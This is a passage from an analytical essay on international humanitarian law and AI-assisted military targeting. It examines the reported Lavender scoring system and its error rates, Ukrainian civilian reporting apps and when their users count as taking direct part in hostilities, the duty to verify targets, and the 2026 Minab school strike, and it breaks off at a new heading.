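The Israeli system Lavender, by contrast, reportedly produced names of people to attack. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024; archived by the AI Incident Database), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, draws on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets in the Gaza war. They described a program that analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100. The rating was for how likely the person was to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group.

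A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200 describes a similar "target machine". Its "hundreds and thousands" of features could include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of the unit's data science centre explained how such a system compared people with known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that humans made the final decisions.

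In *Questions and Answers* (2024), Human Rights Watch identifies the method in that lecture as positive-unlabelled learning and says it believes the system was Lavender or one built on the same technology. Such a model is trained on data about people the army has labelled as members of an armed group and a much larger number it has not labelled. The unlabelled group contains both civilians and undiscovered fighters, so the developers have no confirmed civilians against whom to test the model. They can estimate its errors only by making assumptions, for instance that undiscovered fighters resemble the known ones.

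A model of this kind can be a good way of deciding whom to investigate, so Human Rights Watch judges the statistics too harshly when it concludes that the method is inadequate for identifying lawful targets and relies largely on guesswork. It argues more convincingly that such scores create a presumption that people are targets, while the law presumes that they are civilians. The scores have this effect when an officer treats a high score as decisive unless someone finds a reason to object.

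The training labels were reportedly another weakness. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers. Rescuers regularly talk to officials and travel to bombed sites. A model that learns from their records will give higher scores to other people who do the same, including many with no connection to Hamas.

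The war also made some of the model's features less reliable. On 13 October 2023 Israel ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to leave, so a new address became poor evidence that someone was a fighter. One of Abraham's sources said that Palestinians in the war "change phones all the time". The public accounts do not show whether the army retrained the model to allow for this.

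### The 37,000 names and the 10 per cent error

Four of Abraham's sources said that Lavender, at its peak, marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. By about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and found that it had correctly identified the Hamas affiliation of 90 per cent of them. The army then approved general use of Lavender's lists. The sources said that from then on officers did little more than confirm that a target was male, and that other software tracked many of the men to their homes.

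The reported 10 per cent error is a false discovery rate, because the staff sampled people whom Lavender had flagged. If it held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were wrongly flagged. The false positive rate among Gaza's other residents would then be about 0.16 per cent. But most of those residents were women and children, who were unlikely to stay on the list. If half a million civilian men were at risk, the rate among them would be about 0.7 per cent.

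There are good reasons to doubt that the 10 per cent figure held. The least important is chance. If a random sample of 300 people contains 10 per cent errors, the true rate probably lies between about 7 and 14 per cent. A bigger problem is what the staff counted as correct. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so people could be affiliated with it without belonging to its military wing. If the staff counted a policeman or a civil defence worker as a correct result, the share of people on the list who were legally civilians was higher than 10 per cent. A broad definition also makes high accuracy easier, because more people fit it.

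The army also changed the cut-off score. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that commanders constantly demanded more targets and that on days without enough of them "we attacked at a lower threshold". B. also said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the machine began to flag civil defence staff and police officers. As in the hypothetical territory, people whom an army adds by lowering the cut-off are less likely to be fighters than those already on the list. An error rate measured on a sample from the original list is therefore not reliable for the longer list.

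The Israeli army rejects this account. It told Abraham that it did not use AI to incriminate targets, that its systems were "auxiliary tools", and that an analyst had to examine every target independently. It denied that a kill list of the kind described existed. It has also called the tool a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. In a statement to the Washington Post, carried by the NZ Herald, the army said such tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage" and made the human-led process more accurate.

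Part of this disagreement may be about words, because a program that cross-references records can also score the people in them. The lecture and the book support the claim that Unit 8200 had developed a system that ranked people by their resemblance to known militants, which "simply a database" would not fully describe. The evidence for the number of people flagged, the 10 per cent error, the shifting cut-off and the lack of checks comes from unnamed officers. Their accounts agree with one another, but outsiders have not seen their documents.

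Other researchers have been cautious for the same reason. Wolf uses Lavender as an illustration without assuming that the army used it as reported. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang note in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2024) that it is difficult to establish what part such a system played in a particular use of force without privileged access. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the army used the tools or how it combined them with other intelligence. The army could resolve much of the dispute by publishing how it drew the sample, what it counted as an error and which cut-offs it used.

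### Whether a measured error is better than human judgement

Defenders of scoring systems can fairly say that human analysts also work with probabilities. An analyst who calls a man "clearly" a fighter is making an estimate that perhaps nobody has tested. The strikes on the election workers in Takhar and on Zemari Ahmadi's family in Kabul followed human misjudgements. B. told Abraham that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why a system that uses AI must make more errors than people. If a model looking for the same number of fighters as analysts flagged fewer civilians than they would, an army that refused to use it would endanger civilians.

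That argument is a good reason to reject any demand that software be free of error when people are not, but it does not show that armies have the reliable records they need to measure how often their software is wrong. The staff who checked Lavender's results compared them with other intelligence, which may have contained the same mistakes, such as a phone number filed under the wrong man's name. No one has published an error rate for Israeli analysts working without Lavender, so the claim that the machine was more accurate is unsupported.

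An army using a more accurate method can also kill more civilians if the method lets it attack more people. Before the war, according to Abraham's sources, the army's list of human targets contained a few dozen senior operatives, and officers built a case against each one. If that list had 50 names and one in five was wrong, it would have included ten civilians. A system that is wrong about only one in 20 puts 1,850 civilians on a list of 37,000. The system also finds far more fighters, but under the rule of doubt the army cannot justify attacking a person whose status is in doubt by pointing to others it is certain are fighters.

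Software also repeats its mistakes, whereas a group of analysts may not. If one analyst wrongly believes that civil defence workers are fighters, a colleague may know better. But a model that has learned this error from its training data will apply it to every rescuer in the territory. Repeated mistakes are easier to find, though, so measurement could be most useful here. If most errors in a sample concern rescuers, relatives of fighters and men who have recently acquired a second-hand phone, an army can send everyone who fits those descriptions back for individual investigation.

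According to the officers, the Israeli army stopped examining each flagged person separately on the basis of a sample in which the system was wrong about roughly one person in ten. That error rate was a reason to doubt every name that nobody had examined separately. "Mistakes were treated statistically," one source told Abraham, and an officer who was unsure about a particular man could go ahead because the list as a whole was considered good enough.

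## Whether supplying data makes a civilian a participant

Hundreds of thousands of civilians in Ukraine have signed up to report Russian missiles and drones to their own armed forces, unlike the people whom Lavender reportedly rated, who had not chosen to send the Israeli army anything. Whether the Ukrainians' reporting counts as taking a direct part in hostilities depends on the ICRC's three tests: the harm an act is likely to do, how directly it causes that harm, and whether its purpose is to help one side against the other.

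The table applies the tests to five people, starting with those who know least about the military use of their data.

| Person | Threshold of harm | Direct causation | Belligerent nexus | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of a hacked camera | The footage may help an attack | No, the owner does nothing | No | Protected |
| Phone user whose location an army harvests | The location may help an attack | No, the user only carries a phone | No | Protected |
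| Someone who posts a video of troops publicly | Met if the video is of immediate military use | Usually not, because an army must find it and decide to use it | Depends on the purpose of the post | Usually protected |
| Someone who reports a convoy through a government app | Met if the location is precise and current | Met if the report is an integral part of a specific strike | Usually met | May lose protection |
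| Volunteer who labels images for a targeting unit | Met for images of current targets | Met for a specific strike, not for training data | Met | Depends on the task |

### Unwitting sources

Russian intelligence reportedly hacked two home cameras in Kyiv, and the footage may have helped Russia's missile strikes. The cameras' owners kept their protection because they had done nothing to help Russia. Mačák (2023), in *Will the centre hold?*, cites the ICRC's view that civilians stay protected if they are "totally unaware of the role they are playing" in hostilities. The same reasoning covers people whose location data an army intercepts or buys, whether or not the army was entitled to collect it.

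A camera can become a military objective because of how it is used, even though its owner remains a civilian. Ukraine could hardly justify bombing a camera if it could ask the owner to unplug it. An army that could not ask would still have to count the people in the building as civilians when it weighed the expected harm.

Some people know that they are collecting data but not what it is for. Premise, an American company, paid people in 43 countries, including Afghanistan, for small tasks such as taking photographs and recording food prices. In 2019 it proposed to a US special operations task force that its contributors could map mosques and banks and covertly monitor mobile and Wi-Fi signals. Michael Schmitt discusses the case in *Using Cellphones to Gather and Transmit Military Information, A Postscript* (Lieber Institute, 2022) and concludes that contributors can be direct participants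 if they know, or reasonably should know, the military purpose of their work.

The words "should know" make Schmitt's exception narrower than the ICRC's, which covers anyone who is actually unaware. They also require an attacker to judge what a stranger should have known. For example, a person whom a company pays to photograph a market has little reason to suspect a military purpose, but would have more if the job were to photograph the same checkpoint every morning.

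### Public posts and warnings

A person who films passing troops and posts the video acts deliberately, but perhaps only to warn relatives or record a crime. *International Humanitarian Law and the Growing Involvement of Civilians in Cyber Operations* (Greipl, D'Cunha and colleagues, 2025), a joint report by the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, concludes that people who film for such reasons are not participating in hostilities. Causation is usually missing too, because an army would have to find the video, work out where the troops were and decide to attack them.

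In *Digital Connectivity and Digital Informants in War*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, McDonald (2025) doubts that the law can draw a clear line here. Suppose two people use public images to locate the same military site. One publishes the location and the other sends it to an army. They have done the same work, and it may lead to the same strike. But the sender has contributed to one side's operations, while the publisher may not know who will use the information. That difference largely disappears if the publisher posts in a channel that artillery crews are known to watch and intends them to act on the information.

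Reports can also protect civilians. In Syria, volunteers used an app called Sentry to report warplanes, giving people in the planes' path five to ten minutes to take shelter. Schmitt argues that these volunteers kept their protection from attack even if fighters also heard the warnings, because the app was meant to save civilians. A user who misused it to alert an armed group would be participating directly in hostilities.

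### Ukraine's reporting tools

Ukraine's e-Enemy (eVorog in Ukrainian) is a chatbot that civilians can reach on Telegram or through Diia, the government app they use to pay taxes and renew passports. They can send it the positions of Russian troops, photographs with a location attached, and tips about suspicious people. After validation, the reports go to Delta, the software Ukraine's armed forces use to manage targets, according to *The Erosion of Distinction* (2026), a Small Wars Journal article by the Spanish army officer Alberto Fernández Moreno.

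A separate app, ePPO, collects reports of missiles, drones and aircraft. The user selects the type of threat, points the phone towards it and presses a button. The app takes the position and direction from the phone's GPS and compass. Hathaway, Pe'er and Vera (2025) report in *Crowdsourced War* that the data reach air defence crews within two to seven seconds. Users had sent more than 4 million reports by December 2025, and the app had more than 850,000 verified users in 2026, according to Small Wars Journal's *Citizen Sensors* (2026). The app also warns users about ten minutes before a threat is due to pass overhead.

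Ukrainian forces first credited ePPO with helping to shoot down a missile on 22 October 2022. Several people had reported a Kalibr cruise missile, which flies low and is hard to detect by radar. *Technology and the Civilianization of Warfare* (Peperkamp, 2024) recounts another case from the Financial Times. A civilian who saw a Russian convoy sent its location and a screenshot of a map to STOP Russian War, a Telegram chatbot run by Ukraine's security services. Ukrainian forces attacked the convoy half an hour later.

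The link between report and attack is stronger for the missile, because the crew reportedly fired seconds after receiving the data. In the half hour between the report and the attack on the convoy, Ukrainian forces could also have learned of the convoy from a drone or another caller. But a report, like a lookout's warning, can count as direct participation even if the attackers could have carried out the attack without it.

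### When a report is direct participation

Schmitt and William Biggerstaff, who both teach at US military colleges, examine ePPO in the Lieber Institute's *Are Civilians Reporting With Cell Phones Directly Participating in Hostilities?* (2022). They conclude that sending a report passes all three tests because it is likely to frustrate a Russian attack, it contributes directly to the defence against that attack, and the app exists for this purpose.

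Mačák, an ICRC legal adviser writing in a personal capacity, takes the narrower view that most information civilians send through apps is too general to count as direct participation, and that only information for a specific hostile act can qualify. If every report about the enemy counted, displaced people who told officials where they had seen soldiers would become targets, as would a civilian air traffic controller who reported an approaching military aircraft.

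The two positions on ePPO are closer than their conclusions suggest. Mačák accepts that someone who sends exact coordinates as an integral part of a coordinated attack can be a direct participant. A person who reports a missile's position and course to a crew waiting to fire at it does much the same. Greipl and colleagues would also accept direct causation if the report is the main information behind an attack and clearly linked to it in time. The report may not be the main information if radar is already tracking the missile, but Schmitt and Biggerstaff would count the report anyway.

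There is more room for disagreement about e-Enemy. Fernández Moreno considers reports to such chatbots a clear case of direct participation because some of them feed into the army's targeting system. But a connection between two systems does not show what happens to a particular message. Staff may use a photograph of a tank to direct artillery fire within minutes, combine it with other reports over a week, or discard it as out of date. Only the first comes close to the ICRC's examples of direct participation, and the sender may never learn what happened to the photograph.

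A user could argue that reporting a drone aimed at homes is self-defence. The ICRC accepts that civilians' use of force to defend themselves against an unlawful attack lacks a belligerent nexus, and Mačák extends this to companies that protect their own networks. The argument would fit someone who can see that a drone is heading for an apartment block, but it is weaker for most ePPO reports because a person on the ground rarely knows whether the target is an apartment block or an airbase.

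Peperkamp notes that some moral philosophers would go further and say that Ukrainians who help resist an unjust invasion do nothing that makes it right to kill them. That is not the rule under IHL, because IHL applies equally to both sides.

### A volunteer who labels images

Volunteers who mark tanks in satellite images can be harder to classify than informants, because similar work may have different legal consequences. If they mark a thousand old images to train a detection model, they help build an army's capacity, much like workers in an arms factory. Under the ICRC's test, they keep their protection even if the model later finds targets that people would otherwise have missed.

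If a targeting unit sends civilian volunteers a live drone image and asks which of two trucks carries the launcher, their answer may be an integral part of the strike. They could then be direct participants from hundreds of kilometres away because, as Mačák points out, causation does not depend on physical distance. Volunteers who do this regularly under the unit's command may have become members of the armed forces, whom the enemy may attack at any time. But combatants also have a right to fight and to prisoner-of-war status, which civilian volunteers lack.

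### How long the loss of protection lasts

Greipl and colleagues say that downloading an app does not make anyone a target, regardless of what the app does in the background. Schmitt and Biggerstaff likewise do not count people as participants if they merely leave ePPO running in case a missile passes. They think participation normally begins when someone actively looks for Russian threats to report, although it could begin earlier if the person is preparing to set out on a spotting mission.

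According to Mačák, someone who sends a single report stops participating as soon as they provide the information, even if the photograph stays on their phone. The civilian who reported the convoy would therefore have regained protection well before Ukrainian forces attacked it, unless he kept sending its position.

The main disagreement concerns people who report repeatedly. The ICRC would restore their protection after each report. Schmitt and Biggerstaff reject this "revolving door" and would let an enemy attack someone with a pattern of reporting until that person clearly stops for good. Under their view, a user who stops reporting but keeps the app would bear the risk that the enemy does not notice the change.

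The choice between the ICRC's view and the wider view matters for ePPO's 850,000 users, who have sent four million reports. That is about five each on average, although a minority may have sent most of them. If spotting and reporting a drone takes five minutes, the average user would have been a lawful target for less than half an hour in total on the ICRC's view. On the wider view, the same user could be a lawful target day and night for years if five reports count as a pattern.

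Hathaway and colleagues trace the wider readings to the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when governments were thinking of bomb-makers. They want states, especially the United States, to reconsider readings that could now expose vast numbers of phone users to attack. Military lawyers have reason to worry about someone who guides fire onto their troops every evening, but a rule designed for that person fits badly when it also covers hundreds of thousands of people who occasionally press a button.

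### When any phone may be a sensor

Russian troops in the Ukrainian village of Motyzhyn executed Hennadiy Merchynskyi after finding pictures of their tanks on his phone, according to Hathaway and colleagues. Peperkamp cites reports of Russian soldiers going door to door looking for phones and laptops. DeGroote (2025) recalls in *Learning Lessons From Ukraine* that, at Ukraine's first war crimes trial of the invasion, a court convicted a Russian soldier of shooting a civilian he suspected of using a phone to report his position. An appeals court later reduced the soldier's life sentence.

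The killing in Motyzhyn was unlawful under every interpretation of direct participation. Storing pictures is not a hostile act, and soldiers may not execute a person in their power even if he sent the pictures to an army. They may detain him, and a court may try him, because IHL does not protect civilians from prosecution for taking part in hostilities.

Soldiers who see a stranger holding up a phone face a harder decision. McDonald explains that phones make informants more dangerous than they used to be because a photograph lets an army check a tank's model and may also give its exact position. An army that hears of the tank by word of mouth has to trust the witness's eyesight and knowledge of military vehicles. Any civilian with a smartphone could therefore be helping someone aim at the soldiers, who cannot tell from posture whether the civilian is reporting to the artillery or calling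 a relative.

Under the rule of doubt, soldiers who are unsure whether a civilian is participating must presume that the person is protected. In an ICRC blog post summarising the joint report, Rodenhäuser, D'Cunha and colleagues say that soldiers should refrain from attacking because they will find it difficult to establish why someone near the fighting is using a phone. McDonald objects that a very narrow reading of participation effectively makes informants immune from attack, since no army could time an attack for the second someone presses a button. He is equally troubled by a wide reading, which could cover researchers who study public satellite images at home.

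McDonald is right that the narrow reading will protect some people who help to kill soldiers, but soldiers can still defend themselves. They can fire on someone if they have good reason to believe that person is directing an attack at that moment. Troops who control the area can stop a suspicious phone user and check or confiscate the phone, and troops who do not control it can often move, hide or jam the signal. McDonald proposes training soldiers for such encounters so that units do not each invent their own rules.

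The danger increases if an army uses software to decide whom to suspect. A model could raise a person's suspicion score for having a reporting app, standing near a convoy before an attack, or sending a large file at a time that looks suspicious. These are only proxies for informing, and many frightened residents would share them. In the ICRC's view, even reporting once does not make someone a lasting target, so the people on a list of app users would still be civilians.

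### What states owe the civilians they involve

Most lawyers hold that international humanitarian law allows a state to invite its adult civilians to report on the enemy, since no rule expressly forbids it. Lindsey Cameron and Vincent Chetail disagree, arguing that a state violates the principle of distinction if it uses civilians to take a direct part in hostilities. Mačák finds this argument powerful but doubts that it has a precise legal basis, because Article 48 of Additional Protocol I tells states to distinguish between civilians and combatants, not to keep civilians out of the fighting.

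Mačák relies instead on the duty of constant care and on Article 58, which requires a state to protect people under its control from the dangers of military operations, as far as feasible. Mačák argues that these duties apply when the government asks people to take part in hostilities, because they still have this protection at that point, even if they would give it up by taking part.

These duties support an obligation to tell people what they are risking, but they do not amount to a ban, especially for a country under invasion whose civilians may be safer if they help to shoot down missiles. Dan Maurer, a US Army lawyer, argues in the Lieber Institute's *A State's Legal Duty to Warn its own Civilians* (2023) that the treaties imply a duty to warn without stating it. He imagines a nurse who uses ePPO inside a hospital. Russia would have to warn the hospital before attacking it, and Maurer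 asks why Ukraine, which encouraged the nurse to use the app, should not have to give a warning too.

Maurer found that Ukraine had not warned ePPO's users, and DeGroote makes the same criticism of e-Enemy. Maurer would show users a short notice that they may lose their protection from attack. DeGroote would add that merely using a phone near troops is dangerous. That warning may be more useful to someone in an occupied village than a statement of the law. Greipl and colleagues want warnings during installation and use, and practical advice on reducing the risk. Such advice could include deleting pictures after sending them, because Russian soldiers have searched phones.

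A state must also do everything feasible to keep children under 15 from taking a direct part in hostilities, and the ICRC recommends a limit of 18. ePPO requires users to verify their identity through Diia, which Maurer says is open only to adults. The check also discourages false reports. But it links reporting to a government identity system, and Small Wars Journal warns that informants may stay away if a corrupt official could expose them. The risk of exposure is even greater in a town that the enemy might capture along with its officials' computers.

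DeGroote also argues that Ukraine broke the duty to separate military objectives from civilian objects by putting e-Enemy inside Diia. An attack on the reporting tool could disable the service people use to renew passports. Ukraine could answer that Article 58 requires only what is feasible, and that in the first weeks of the invasion it needed an app people already had and understood. That argument weakened as the war went on and the government had time to move the tool elsewhere. DeGroote considers ePPO a better model because people download it separately, although its identity check keeps it from being fully independent of Diia.

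Separating reporting tools from public services also gives people a choice. McDonald points out that civilians find it hard to stay out of a war if they cannot use public services without carrying a reporting tool. For work that comes close to the fighting, Greipl and colleagues suggest that a state should enlist the people it needs or at least inform them of the risks. Enlisting 850,000 occasional spotters would make no sense, but a volunteer who helps a targeting unit every day could reasonably expect to be enlisted.

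### When technology companies become targets

The same three tests apply to a technology company's employees, who are civilians. Greipl and colleagues say that defending a military network against an enemy's cyber operation could be direct participation, but sharing warnings to protect a hospital's network would not be. Selling hacking tools to an army is comparable to making weapons, which is not direct participation either. An engineer defending a power company may not know whether the intruder is a criminal or an enemy army, so it is doubtful that the work has a belligerent nexus.

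The rule for objects applies to servers. A data centre becomes a military objective if its use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying or disabling it would offer a definite military advantage. Storing intelligence for current strikes could meet the first condition. The second may not be met if the network would immediately reroute the traffic to other machines, in which case the building remains a civilian object.

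If both conditions are met, the attacker must still weigh the harm to civilians who depend on the same servers. Greipl and colleagues therefore advise companies to keep military and civilian customers apart where they can. The servers' location also matters. Microsoft reportedly stored Israeli recordings in the Netherlands. Even if those recordings had made the servers a military objective under IHL, the UN Charter would still have strictly limited any attack on them, because the Netherlands was not a party to the war.

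## The duty to verify targets

Before an army bombs a data centre, it must find out whose files the servers hold. Article 57 of AP I requires this kind of check for people as well as buildings. The duty is probably also customary law in every kind of armed conflict.

Article 57(2)(a) gives the people who plan or decide on an attack three duties:

- They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and has no special protection, such as a hospital has.
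- They must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics, so as to avoid incidental harm to civilians or at least minimise it.
- They must not launch the attack if they expect excessive incidental harm.

Article 57(2)(b) contains the further duty to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian.

An attacker can meet one of these duties and breach another. For example, a commander might confirm that a man is a fighter and then destroy his apartment block, when a small missile would have killed only him. The commander has verified the target but has not minimised the harm to the man's neighbours.

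The duty to verify also begins well before anyone chooses a weapon. Wolf quotes a committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the international tribunal's prosecutor. It said a commander must "set up an effective intelligence gathering system" and direct troops to use the available technical means to identify targets. A commander who runs a system that cannot tell a barracks from a school may therefore have failed in this duty before anyone reviews the first target.

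### What counts as feasible

AP I does not define "feasible". The ICRC reads it as possible in practice in all the circumstances, which matches the usual wording, "practicable or practically possible", found in a 1980 treaty on incendiary weapons. An army does not have to send a patrol through a minefield to look inside a warehouse, but it must check a recent satellite image of the warehouse if it has one.

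Wolf reads this wording to mean that a measure is feasible if its humanitarian benefit, mainly the number of civilians it saves from death or injury, outweighs its military disadvantages. These might include delay, extra staff, danger to soldiers or enemy fighters escaping. Wolf adds that this is not the proportionality test and that the benefits and disadvantages need not be in balance, but someone still has to decide which prevail.

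Suppose an army has 1,000 buildings on its target list, and ten of them are civilian. An attack on one of those ten would kill 20 people on average. Comparing each building with a recent image takes an analyst ten minutes and would catch eight of the ten mistakes. Checking the whole list would take about 167 hours and save about 160 lives, so both readings of the duty require the check.

The readings can give different answers when a check is easy but unlikely to matter. If analysts photographed an isolated radar station yesterday, a second look today is still practicable, and the usual wording seems to require it. On Wolf's reading, the army could skip it to avoid a delay. The opposite may happen when a check is very burdensome but could save many people. Wolf's reading might require sending agents into an enemy city to see whether 300 people are sheltering in a suspected command bunker,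 while a commander could plausibly call that impracticable.

A more serious difficulty is that the benefit of a check depends on how many targets are wrong, which an army may not know until it checks. If the army in the example believed that only one entry in 10,000 was wrong, it would expect the same 167 hours of work to save fewer than two lives. An army that trusts its database too much could therefore decide that checking is not worth the time. Wolf partly addresses this problem by treating measuring a system's error rate as the first precaution.

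The usual wording is closer to the treaty, which requires "everything feasible" and makes no exception for easy checks that don't seem worth the trouble. Wolf's comparison is more useful for choosing between checks that take a lot of resources when an army cannot do them all.

### Five stages where an error can enter

Wolf divides targeting with AI decision support into stages and argues that the duty to verify covers each of them. In one example, an army carefully establishes that a factory is a military objective, then orders its pilots to bomb from too high to distinguish it from similar civilian factories. If the duty applied only to the assessment, the army could lawfully make that assessment useless by identifying the factory carelessly.

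The table gives one possible error and one possible check for each stage.

| Stage | Error that could kill a civilian | Check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification: deciding which groups are lawful targets | The army counts everyone who works for an armed group's government as a fighter, including rescuers | A lawyer tests the definition against the rules on membership before anyone builds a list |
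| Choice of method | Image-recognition software mistakes a water tanker for a missile launcher in fog | Engineers compare the software's mistakes with those of analysts in the same weather |
| Choice of features | A model trained where all the fighters came from one ethnic group gives high scores to civilians of that group elsewhere | Engineers test the model on known civilians in the new area |
| Classification | The software merges the records of two men with the same name | An analyst goes back to the raw records or consults a source the software did not use |
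| Identification and location | The fighter's phone is in his brother's pocket | Someone confirms the face or voice of the person carrying the phone |

The choice of method can greatly affect accuracy. Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. The software has probably improved since then, but the figures show why a commander needs to know how well a system works in current conditions, not just on average.

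At the classification stage, an officer can judge from the software's own data whether its proposal seems plausible, or apply a test that the software has not used. The reported check that each of Lavender's targets was male is a test of the second kind, but it would not detect a misclassified male rescuer or fighter's brother.

If an army starts with a wrong definition of a fighter, checks later in the process cannot correct it. For example, if the definition includes rescuers, an accurate model and a diligent analyst will help the army find rescuers to target.

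### "Where's Daddy?" and attacks on homes

Soldiers have usually had to answer only one question about a person in front of them. A patrol that meets armed men asks whether they belong to the enemy, and a team hunting a particular commander asks whether this is the man. A system that picks a name from a database and later locates that person has to establish both affiliation and identity, and can get either wrong.

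In its investigation of Lavender, +972 Magazine reported that the Israeli program "Where's Daddy?" tracked men on the target list and alerted officers when they reached home, where the army then attacked them. The investigation did not explain which sensors the program used. Wolf points out that it is unknown whether the program only located a target or also helped confirm his identity.

If 90 per cent of the men on a list are fighters and 90 per cent of the alerts are correct, only 81 per cent of strikes will find a fighter at home, assuming the two kinds of error are unrelated. In 9 per cent of strikes, the listed man will be home but will be a civilian. In the other 10 per cent, he will be elsewhere, and the bomb will hit whoever is in the house. The sample that Israeli intelligence staff reportedly checked from Lavender's list could not have revealed these location errors. Delay makes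 them more likely, since a man who came home at eight may have left by midnight. One officer told the investigation that the army had often bombed a house when the target was not in it.

Even when the alert is correct, the attacker still has to minimise incidental harm. A man at home in the evening is likely to be with his wife, children and parents, and Wolf writes that attacking him there would appear to maximise the harm to civilians. Going home does not make a fighter immune, however, and an army could lawfully attack him there if it could not find him anywhere else and the expected harm to his family was not excessive.

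This defence is weak for an army that has tracking software, because data that show a man arriving home will usually show him leaving too. The army could wait until he was on an open road, unless the road was so crowded that a strike there would be worse. The officers said they bombed men at home because it was easier. The Israeli army has denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

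### The school in Minab

The Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, stood next to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, in a building that had once belonged to the base. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that between 2013 and 2016 a fence was built between the school and the base, and the watchtowers were removed. The school had three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls.

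In February 2026 the Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the US military's database of foreign targets, still listed the building as part of the base. Officers at US Central Command reportedly produced coordinates from that entry without comparing it with current images. An analyst had noted that the building was a school, but the note was in a digital tool not connected to the target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on press investigations, adds that the agency was late moving to a newer database.

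CNN reported that US forces ignored intelligence warnings before the Minab school strike. Analysts had been unable to update all the old entries before the war began, according to The New Arab's summary of CNN's findings, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. "It was obviously old info," one source told CNN.

On the morning of 28 February, the school's staff heard that war had begun and started calling parents to collect their children. Many parents said they had half an hour or less. Airwars (2026) reports that at least two missiles then hit the school and the pharmacy beside it, while Iran's education ministry counted three. A Red Crescent doctor said that after the first explosion the staff moved a group of pupils to the prayer room, which the second missile hit.

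Fragments of the missiles matched the Tomahawk, and a video showed a Tomahawk hitting the base next door. The United States is the only country in the war known to have this missile. Michigan Public's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) describes signs of a precision strike on the whole military complex, and a UN fact-finding mission later concluded that the missiles were aimed at the school building itself. The planners had therefore located their target correctly but misjudged what it was. In Belgrade in 1999, by contrast, US forces got the location wrong and bombed the Chinese embassy, which they had taken for a different building.

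The interval between the missiles matters for the duty to cancel an attack. A teacher who survived said that the second missile struck less than a minute after the first, which would have left almost no time to examine the damage and call off the second. If the interval was longer, investigators need to establish whether anyone examined the damage before the second missile struck.

News reports have put the number of dead at between about 165 and 180. In April the local prosecutor lowered Iran's official figure from 168 to 156, which includes an unborn child. Airwars has identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Its count is the best supported because its researchers compared Iranian officials' lists with independent sources. Boys studied on the ground floor of Shajarah Tayyebeh, which many reports call a girls' school, and the prosecutor counted 73 boys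 and 47 girls among the dead.

Public information could have saved the people at the school if the planners had used it. The school had been online for years and appeared on open maps, and anyone could buy satellite images that showed its sports field. People had produced some of this material for ordinary purposes, like the phone records that armies search to find fighters, but here it could have helped protect civilians. The Decoder describes a proposal for software that would compare target lists with services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. If it flagged 5 per cent of 13,000 targets, analysts would have 650 sites to examine. An enemy could label a barracks as a school, so a mismatch should lead an analyst to check the site, not decide whether it is a lawful target.

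It is therefore hard to argue that verification was infeasible, since the building could not move and nothing prevented the United States from seeing it. Just Security finds such old data difficult to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible. Human Rights Watch's *Middle East conflict attacks on civilians and harms to children must end* (2026) says the United States appears not to have taken all feasible precautions.

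### AI's part and the unpublished inquiry

No public evidence shows that Maven proposed the school as a target. Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026) summarises a Semafor report in which former military officials and others familiar with the operation blamed human error. Officials have also said an AI tool was unlikely to have caused the mistake.

AI could have contributed without misidentifying anything. Just Security suggests that a system such as Maven may have taken the old label from the database and given it "a false aura of analytical confidence". *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) likewise argues that AI can amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which officers make judgements. The targeting systems' logs could show whether this happened at Minab, but the Pentagon has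 not released them.

Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with the 2021 drone strike in Kabul and a 2015 attack on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people. The comparison is a good reason not to assume that AI was to blame for Minab, since US forces have made grave mistakes about civilian targets without it.

On 7 March, President Trump told reporters that the strike was "done by Iran", according to ProPublica. Four days later, The New York Times (2026) reported that the military's own preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible. In the summer, Trump said he had not read the Pentagon's report and added, "I don't think it was us" (Iron Mountain Daily News, 2026). The United States has officially acknowledged only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the neighbouring base.

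The full inquiry has been slow to reach the public. On 19 May the head of Central Command said that it was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). On 13 July members of Congress demanded its findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). Analysts almost always begin a separate review of all the intelligence on a strike and its effects immediately after a noteworthy attack, but Egypt Independent reports that nobody had begun one for this strike by early July.

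In October Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials intended to withhold the report until after the midterm elections of 3 November. Bloomberg had earlier found that Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). The report had apparently still not appeared by early December.

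### Whether speed lowers the duty

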